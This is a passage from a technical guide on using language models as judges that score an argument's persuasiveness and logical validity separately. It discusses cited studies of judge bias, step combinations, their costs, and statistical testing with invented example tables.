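| 3 | It would make about half of readers lean toward it | The conclusion is more likely than not |
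| 4 | It would convince many readers | The conclusion is very likely; it is false only in unusual cases |
| 5 | It would convince most readers | The conclusion must be true; there is no possible case where it is false |

Only a 5 means the argument is strictly valid. The lower scores allow for everyday arguments that try to make a conclusion likely. The validity anchors refer to possible cases and avoid words such as "rigorous" and "compelling", which could describe a text's tone as well as its logic. The persuasiveness anchors name an audience because persuasiveness depends on who is reading.

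Judges' scores depend on how a rubric's levels are numbered as well as how they are defined. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels but kept each level's definition. After being converted back to the original numbering, the scores disagreed with the original scores more than two identical runs disagreed with each other. A high number should therefore mean "more" on both the persuasiveness and validity scales, and anyone relying on anchors should check whether renumbering the levels changes the converted scores.

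It is also best to stop at two scales. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that every added dimension gives the ratings more ways to interfere with one another.

### The bus-fare texts on two scales

The table below gives invented scores for the four bus-fare texts, with persuasiveness first and validity second:

| Text | Separation works | Style affects validity | Validity decides both |
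|---|---|---|---|
| Plain invalid | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ornate invalid | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Plain valid | 3, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Ornate valid | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 |

When a model successfully scores persuasiveness and validity separately, ornate wording raises only the persuasiveness scores. The valid argument can still be more persuasive than the invalid one when both are worded plainly, because some readers will notice the fallacy.

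When style affects the validity score, the ornate invalid text gets the same validity score as the plain valid one. Ornate style raises both the validity and persuasiveness scores by an average of 1.5 points, so the judge is in effect not scoring them separately.

When a judge bases both scores on validity alone, its validity scores are perfect, but its persuasiveness scores add no information. It would be fine for checking logic but useless for predicting how readers will react.

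If the best-reasoned arguments in a test set are also the best written, the set can't distinguish these three judges. It needs texts that should get a high score on one measure and a low score on the other, such as the ornate invalid text and the plain valid one.

### Debates where persuasiveness and logic diverged

Scoring persuasiveness and validity separately is useful only if the two often differ in practice. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* provides evidence that they do. The study collected 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in Britain. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine configurations of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, with each model working alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could look up material.

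For the subjective ranking, crowdworkers read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgments. For the logical ranking, the debates followed formal rules under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A debate that ran out of time or turns was a draw.

The nine model configurations took the top nine places for subjective persuasiveness, but a student came first in the logical ranking, and students took five of its top ten places. That student came 15th for subjective persuasiveness. The most persuasive configuration, GPT-4o in a team with lookup, came 13th on logic. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

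The logical ranking isn't a measure of validity, though. The software relied on each model to report whether it had lost, so a model that rarely declared itself beaten could rank well despite poor arguments. The two rankings also used different material, since crowdworkers saw excerpts while the logical result depended on the whole debate. With one topic, 192 debates and no significance tests, individual places could easily change. Crowdworkers often disagreed about individual pairs too (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although their overall ranking was stable across most demographic groups.

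The study supports having two scales, but it can't show that a model judge can use them separately, because people made the persuasiveness judgments.

### Judges that reward agreement

A persuasiveness score can reflect the judge's own opinions as well as the text's style. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments on a seven-point scale. In one example, the judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. It praised the second sentence for relying on evidence, although the sentence contained none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

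For harmful claims, the average score gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 to 2.56 points across the models with published figures. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points. The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed, but none corrected the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Instructions to be independent made the gap larger in 35% to 43% of conditions.

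In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analyzed, the judge identified the argument's lack of evidence but still gave it a high score. Structure-first prompting may therefore not be enough, because a judge can list an argument's faults correctly without lowering the argument's score.

One defense of the judges is that true claims may be more persuasive. To test this, the researchers trained a small model on invented documents about a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. Training on documents that praised him raised the model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6, though the average rise for such statements was about 1.2 points. Training on critical documents lowered the scores. Since there are no facts about Anvik, the training alone must have changed the scores.

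A model could still treat its training documents as evidence of what readers already believe, and expect those readers to be easy to convince. That would be a reasonable way to predict persuasion, but it wouldn't follow an instruction to rate rhetoric alone. Anchors that specify what the audience believes would make it clearer whether the judge should predict persuasion or rate only the rhetoric.

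The same bias affected other kinds of judging. When well-written essays had the same structure but different conclusions, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed by 2.76 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.24. Most of the models with published results are small or more than a year old, so newer judges may do better. But judges differ so much that it is worth testing each one for this bias.

### Why neutral wording doesn't remove plausibility

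If a judge's beliefs affect its persuasiveness scores, they may affect its validity scores too. The argument that John Paul II was a pope because he resided at the Vatican is invalid but has a true conclusion. The argument that toasters are time-travel devices because they are made of gold is valid but has a false conclusion. Neither argument uses ornate language, so if a judge gets both wrong, the plausibility of the conclusions probably misled it.

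Neutral rewriting can't prevent this error. A rewriter can remove an author's style, but a faithful rewrite has to keep the conclusion, and plausibility depends on the conclusion itself. Mahbub and Feng found a similar limit when their judges kept agreeing with their own wrong answers after the difference in style was gone.

Replacing an argument's subject matter with letters or made-up words removes plausibility, but this only works for arguments whose validity depends on their form. Many everyday arguments depend on what the words mean or how strong the evidence is, and a judge can't assess either once the subject matter is gone.

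### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this error and looked for its cause inside the models. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters classified them as valid or invalid. The results for two of the models, as percentages correct, were:

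| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain-of-thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

They summarized the bias as the content effect (CE):

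CE = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

Here A is accuracy as a fraction, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A CE of 0 means plausibility has no effect on verdicts, and a CE of 1 means it determines them. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the CE is ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced it to 0.096 for that model, and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B.

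To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity just before each answer. This activity is a long list of numbers at each layer. They subtracted the average activity before "invalid" answers from the average before "valid" answers to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by having the models classify statements as true or false.

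The validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For validity and two control concepts, it was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged validity could reverse its verdict, so the overlap can cause errors. The content effect also tended to be larger where the two directions were more similar.

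This suggests a remedy that changes the model's activity instead of its prompt. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activity on the validity task and on the plausibility task, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activity at one layer. The CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 for Qwen3-14B.

For Qwen2.5-32B, however, accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility. Chain-of-thought prompting is the better remedy for short deductive arguments like these. It raised accuracy to 94.6% and doesn't require access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't provide.

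A syllogism is easy to check step by step, but a judge's beliefs may have more influence when an argument is longer. The test set should therefore include both longer arguments and short ones like those about the pope and the toasters. The CE formula works for any set of arguments whose validity and plausibility are known.

### What a persuasiveness score measures

Validity has an agreed definition, but persuasiveness can mean several things, such as changing a reader's opinion, getting someone to donate, or impressing a panel. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested whether these are the same ability by running nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The tests included changing a simulated person's stance, writing a rationale for a judge to assess, convincing another model of a false claim, and playing a con artist.

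Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, and correcting for random error raised it only to 0.29. For the five most advanced models, it was 0.00. Model rankings were fairly similar across five tests of honest persuasion (0.56) but almost unrelated across three tests of manipulation (0.03).

Part of the disagreement came from models that refused to manipulate. Excluding refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation to 0.34. General ability explained some of the agreement, since one test ranked the models in almost the same order as standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

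These tests rated the persuasiveness of models rather than of individual texts, so the figures don't show how well a judge can score an essay. They do show that a persuasiveness score of 4 means little without a stated audience and outcome. In the test where a judge compared written rationales, its verdicts matched people's 77% of the time, so a judge can do reasonably well when the question is specific.

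Predicting whose mind an argument will change is harder. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) uses discussions from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed it. Models scored pairs of replies, one successful and one not. When they saw only the reply, they scored the successful one higher 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the original post raised this to between 59% and 62%. A judge should therefore be told what the reader believed beforehand, but even then its persuasiveness score is only a rough guide to what will persuade a particular person.

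### What happens if the scores are averaged

Averaging the two scores puts style back into the result. If w is the weight given to persuasiveness, then:

combined score = w × persuasiveness + (1 − w) × validity

effect of style on the combined score = w × (effect on persuasiveness) + (1 − w) × (effect on validity)

When a combined score gives persuasiveness a weight of w, it includes w times the effect of style on the persuasiveness score, even if style has no effect on the validity score. A simple average of the two scores includes half of that effect.

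In the bus-fare table, when separation works, the plain valid text scores 3 for persuasiveness and 5 for validity, and the ornate invalid text scores 4 and 2. The valid text leads by three points on validity but by only one point on the average (4 to 3). If better writing raised the invalid text's persuasiveness to 5, and the plain text scored only 2, their averages would tie at 3.5, and giving persuasiveness any more weight than validity would put the invalid text ahead.

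Wu and Aji advise against merging separate ratings because there is no clear way to weight them. A program can learn the weights from examples. Labruna and colleagues tried this with scores for six persuasion strategies, such as attacking an opponent's reputation. For OpenAI's o3, a trained classifier picked the successful reply 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a simple average. The gains for the other four models were not statistically significant. The classifier learned from replies that had changed someone's mind, so it learned to predict persuasion. Predicting validity from combined scores would require examples labeled for validity.

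Anyone who needs a single number for the quality of the reasoning should use the validity score alone. If persuasiveness matters too, as it might to a debate coach, they can set a minimum validity score and rank the arguments that meet it by persuasiveness. Arguments that score much higher for persuasiveness than for validity, such as 5 and 2, are the most likely to mislead readers, so a person should check them first.

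## Combining the steps and testing them on your own arguments

Few tasks need neutral rewriting, structure-first prompting and separate scores together. Each step requires extra calls to the model and can add errors, so it makes sense to start with the steps that suit the task and add others only if a test shows that they help.

| Task | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the logic of arguments | Structure-first prompting, with a rater that sees only the list | The list leaves out most of the rhetoric, so a full rewrite may add little |
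| Choosing the better of two proofs | Neutral rewriting of both proofs | A short list of premises could omit the very steps that the judge has to check |
| Judging a debate where delivery counts | Separate scores, with persuasiveness scored from the original speech and validity from a list | A rewrite would remove the delivery |
| Screening many texts cheaply | The baseline instruction alone | It takes one call per text |

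A judge should also check a proof in pieces. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, found that the judges detected more errors when they assessed small parts of an agent's work than when they gave one verdict on the whole.

A cheap model may be enough for screening. In Soumik's tests on pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per pair, while Claude Sonnet 4, using the same method, agreed 69.5% of the time at about $0.015. But rejecting a valid argument can do much more harm than passing an invalid one. A person who reads everything that passes can still catch the invalid argument, but nobody will see the valid one that was rejected.

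### Which step comes first

A rewriter can delete words that the extractor needs. Suppose it drops the "so" from the plain invalid bus-fare argument, leaving three statements: every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders, our city gained riders, our city scrapped its fares. Nothing now marks the conclusion. If the extractor picks "our city gained riders", the list becomes the valid argument, and the judge will approve it. This is a realistic risk because Van Nuenen found that words like "because" and "therefore" became rarer in rewritten text.

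Extracting first is usually safer. The extractor labels the premises and conclusion in the original text, and a later call replaces any loaded words in the list with neutral ones. Because the conclusion is already labeled, losing a linking word such as "so" during the rewrite does no harm. Rewriting first makes sense if the extractor keeps listing praise as a premise, provided that the rewriter preserves the linking words.

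Errors made early also pass to every later step. In the human check by Ji and colleagues, 95% of plain rewrites kept the substance of the original, and Pirozelli and colleagues' system found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. If both rates applied to the same arguments and the errors were independent, about 88% of arguments would reach the rater with their substance preserved and their main conclusion correctly identified. Checking the final list against the original text rather than the rewrite gives the checker a chance to catch both kinds of error.

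### Published combinations

No published study appears to test all three steps together. TRACE comes closest. Zhao and colleagues tried this method after finding that strict instructions to ignore citations produced too many ties. It combines rewriting with a kind of reconstruction. One model call turns both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links and missing support. The records leave out source labels and formatting. A second call compares the records without seeing the original answers.

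The table shows how often judges chose the more complete of two correct answers. The instruction in the middle column told them to ignore citation style unless it changed the substance:

| Judge | Instruction only | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.0% | 96.5% |

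Three judges gained from TRACE, while GPT-5.5 and Gemma did just as well with a single call. An earlier version kept only what mattered for correctness and could discard the supporting steps that made one answer better, so the record has to include everything the judge is supposed to assess.

The source of the gain is unclear because the first call receives both answers and records missing support, so it may already determine which answer is better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating the two calls to future work. Removing the "missing support" field would be a simple way to start.

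Steps that help separately can also interfere with each other. Soumik found that chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%, a rubric alone changed nothing, and judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy to 70%. If these effects added up, all three steps together would give 83%, but the combination gave 78%. The gap is about ten of the 200 items, so some of it may be chance. Yin and colleagues didn't test their warning and their self-review together.

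### Calls and tokens

The estimates below assume a 500-token argument (about 375 words), 200 tokens of instructions per call, a 400-token rewrite, a 200-token list, and 100 tokens for each score or check. Rewriting includes a call that compares the claims in the rewrite with the original, and structure-first prompting includes a call that checks the list. A separate call scores the original argument for persuasiveness.

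| Steps | Calls per argument | Tokens per argument |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline instruction | 1 | 800 |
| Separate scores | 2 | 1,600 |
| Structure-first | 3 | 2,400 |
| Rewriting | 3 | 3,000 |
| Structure-first and separate scores | 4 | 3,200 |
| Rewriting and separate scores | 4 | 3,800 |
| Rewriting and structure-first | 5 | 4,600 |
| All three | 6 | 5,400 |

All three steps together use nearly seven times as many tokens as the baseline. A model that reasons at length before answering may write thousands of extra tokens per call, in which case total token use would depend more on the number of calls than on the length of the argument.

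Cost can rise faster than the number of tokens. TRACE used about four times as many tokens as a single call but cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, probably because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Running TRACE on GPT-5.5 cost roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons.

Asking for both scores in one call would save money, and it doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared one call for a whole rubric with one call per criterion on RiceChem, a set of student chemistry answers. For three judges, the differences ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But chemistry rubric items are probably easier to judge separately than persuasiveness and validity.

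### Judging both versions

A rewrite can also help check the verdict. The judge rates the original and the neutral version in separate calls with the same instructions, and a person reviews the argument if the verdicts differ. This takes three calls and about 2,600 tokens, because the claims in the two texts need to be compared only if the verdicts differ.

A disagreement has several possible causes, and its direction gives a clue:

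| Verdict on the original | Verdict on the neutral version | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Invalid | The rhetoric misled the judge, or the rewriter dropped a premise or a word such as "every" |
| Invalid | Valid | The rewriter repaired the argument, or the judge penalized the ornate style |

Either pattern can also occur because the model's verdicts vary between repeated runs of the same prompt, and neither pattern shows which verdict is correct. The reviewer should first compare the two texts, because a verdict on an altered argument doesn't apply to the original.

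Agreement between the two verdicts is only limited evidence that they are correct. A judge that accepts the argument about John Paul II because its conclusion is true will probably accept it in any style. When Lee and colleagues gave judges a second look at competing mathematical solutions, with an extra solution for a rival answer, the judges changed 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones, so a changed verdict was a useful sign that the first choice was wrong. But on problems where the judges had disagreed with one another, only 46.9% of the choices the judges kept were correct, compared with 30.3% of choices before the second look. A reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of arguments on which the two verdicts agreed.

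Recording every disagreement as a tie, instead of giving it to a person to decide, can make a judge less accurate. Soumik tried this with judges that read each pair of answers in both orders. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because many of the discarded verdicts had been right.

### A test with eight conditions

Each of the three steps can be on or off, which gives eight conditions (2 × 2 × 2). With all three off, the judge reads the original text with the baseline instruction about rhetoric, which stays in place in all eight conditions.

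Testing every combination takes more work than adding one step at a time, but it reveals steps that interfere with or duplicate each other. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for testing multi-part AI systems, took this approach with a system that looks up documents before answering. It found that the effect of the document search depended on which model wrote the answers (p = 0.002), which changing one part at a time would have missed.

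A suitable test set has 200 ornate arguments on different subjects, 100 valid and 100 invalid. The tester should develop the prompts using other arguments, because prompts tuned on the test set will look better than they are. A second run on plain versions of the same arguments will show whether a step makes the model's judgments worse when there is no rhetoric to remove.

Testing separate scoring requires a different setup from normal use, because a persuasiveness score from its own call can't change the validity verdict. The tester should compare a final call that requests only a validity score with one that also requests a persuasiveness score. If the judge gets only a rewrite or a list, the tester can ignore the persuasiveness score, because it doesn't reflect the original wording.

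Conditions that use the same rewrite or list should share one copy of it. Otherwise, chance differences between two rewrites could be mistaken for the effect of another step. Sharing also reduces the total to 14 calls per argument, or 2,800 for the whole set. Running each final verdict five times, as Ayyagari recommends, raises the total for the set to 9,200.

These invented results show the percentage of correct validity verdicts in each condition:

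| | Validity score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline instruction | 70 | 70 |
| Rewriting | 74 | 74 |
| Structure-first | 77 | 76 |
| Rewriting and structure-first | 77 | 77 |

Rewriting adds four points by itself, but nothing once structure-first prompting is in place. A formula from *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures this kind of overlap:

interaction = actual result − (baseline + the separate effect of each step)

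Here it gives 77 − (70 + 4 + 7 + 0) = −4, so the full combination does four points worse than expected from the separate effects. This figure combines interactions between two steps with any interaction among all three, but the eight conditions provide enough information to separate them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) lists the eight terms of such a design as an overall average, three single-factor effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

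*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which varies what a judge sees when it checks answers, instead divides the total gain among the factors with Shapley values. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In the invented results, structure-first prompting gets 4.8 points, rewriting 2.3 and asking for both scores −0.2, which add up to the full gain of 7 before rounding. Rewriting gets credit because it helps when added first. The direct comparison is more useful for deciding whether to keep rewriting, and it shows that removing it from the combination with structure-first prompting loses no points.

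### McNemar's test

In the invented results, structure-first prompting raises the number of correct verdicts from 140 to 154 out of 200. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gain. It suits this design because both conditions judge the same arguments, so each argument has a pair of verdicts:

| | Correct with the step | Wrong with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at baseline | 130 | 10 |
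| Wrong at baseline | 24 | 36 |

The 166 arguments on which the step made no difference to correctness can't show whether it helps, so the test uses only the other 34. If the step had no real effect, it should spoil about as many verdicts as it corrects. With b for the number spoiled and c for the number corrected, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|10 − 24| − 1)² / (10 + 24) = 169 / 34 = 4.97

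Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more conservative. A statistic of 4.97 gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a step with no real effect would produce an imbalance at least this large about 3% of the time. If fewer than about 25 verdicts changed, an exact version of the test, which treats each change as a coin flip, is better.

A step can change many verdicts without making the judge more accurate. When Soumik combined chain-of-thought prompting, a rubric and judging in both orders, about a fifth of GPT-4o's roughly 400 verdicts changed. Of these, 42 became correct and 39 became incorrect, a net gain of three.

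The test assumes that the arguments are independent. If the set contains four versions of each argument, as the bus-fare table does, a judge that gets one wrong may get all four wrong, and the p-value will be too small. The tester can avoid this by using only one version of each argument per test.

Comparing seven conditions with the baseline also makes it more likely that at least one will look better by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by ranking the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on. The p-value of 0.03 would not pass if it were the smallest of the seven. The tester can use it without correction only if they chose that comparison in advance.

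Detecting small gains requires a large test set. Soumik estimates that a test with 400 items can reliably detect an improvement of 4 to 5 points, while one with 200 items can reliably detect only an improvement of about 6 or 7 points or more.

### Reporting valid and invalid arguments separately

The same seven-point gain can hide a loss:

| | Corrected | Spoiled | Correct at baseline | Correct with the step |
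|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invalid arguments | 22 | 1 | 60 | 81 |
| 100 valid arguments | 2 | 9 | 80 | 73 |
| All 200 | 24 | 10 | 140 | 154 |

The step has made the judge stricter, so it catches many more fallacies but also rejects more valid arguments. If 90% of the arguments in actual use are valid, accuracy will fall from 78% to about 74%, even though it rose on the balanced test set. The drop in accuracy on valid arguments has an exact p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance, but a tester who expects mostly valid arguments should test the judge on more of them before adopting the step.

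In an extreme case from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a checklist of twelve generated checks caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. A checklist of six handwritten checks also caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. The two checklists would have scored equally on a test that used only flawed reports.

Structured input can have a similar effect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge that received a map of the evidence as text caught 97.9% of the faults, but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the full source document. A list of premises is much simpler than such a map, but it could also lead a judge to report gaps that aren't in the original text.

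### When to drop a step

These rules cover the most common reasons for dropping a step:

- Drop a step if removing it from the chosen combination doesn't noticeably lower accuracy. A small test can't rule out a small benefit, but a benefit that small may not justify several extra calls.
- Drop a step if it would lower accuracy on the mix of valid and invalid arguments that the judge will actually see, whatever it does on a balanced set.
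- Drop a step that makes scores less sensitive to style but also less sensitive to substance.
- Drop rewriting if too few planted flaws survive it, or if the rater sees only a list of premises and the rewrite doesn't improve that list.
- Drop structure-first prompting if the judge handles it badly. *Time to REFLECT* found that detailed rubrics sometimes hurt weaker judges when they had to assess a long chain of reasoning.
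- Drop the persuasiveness score if nobody uses it and asking for it doesn't improve the validity verdicts.

A step that helps one model may not help another. TRACE, for example, did not help GPT-5.5, so a new judge model needs a new test.
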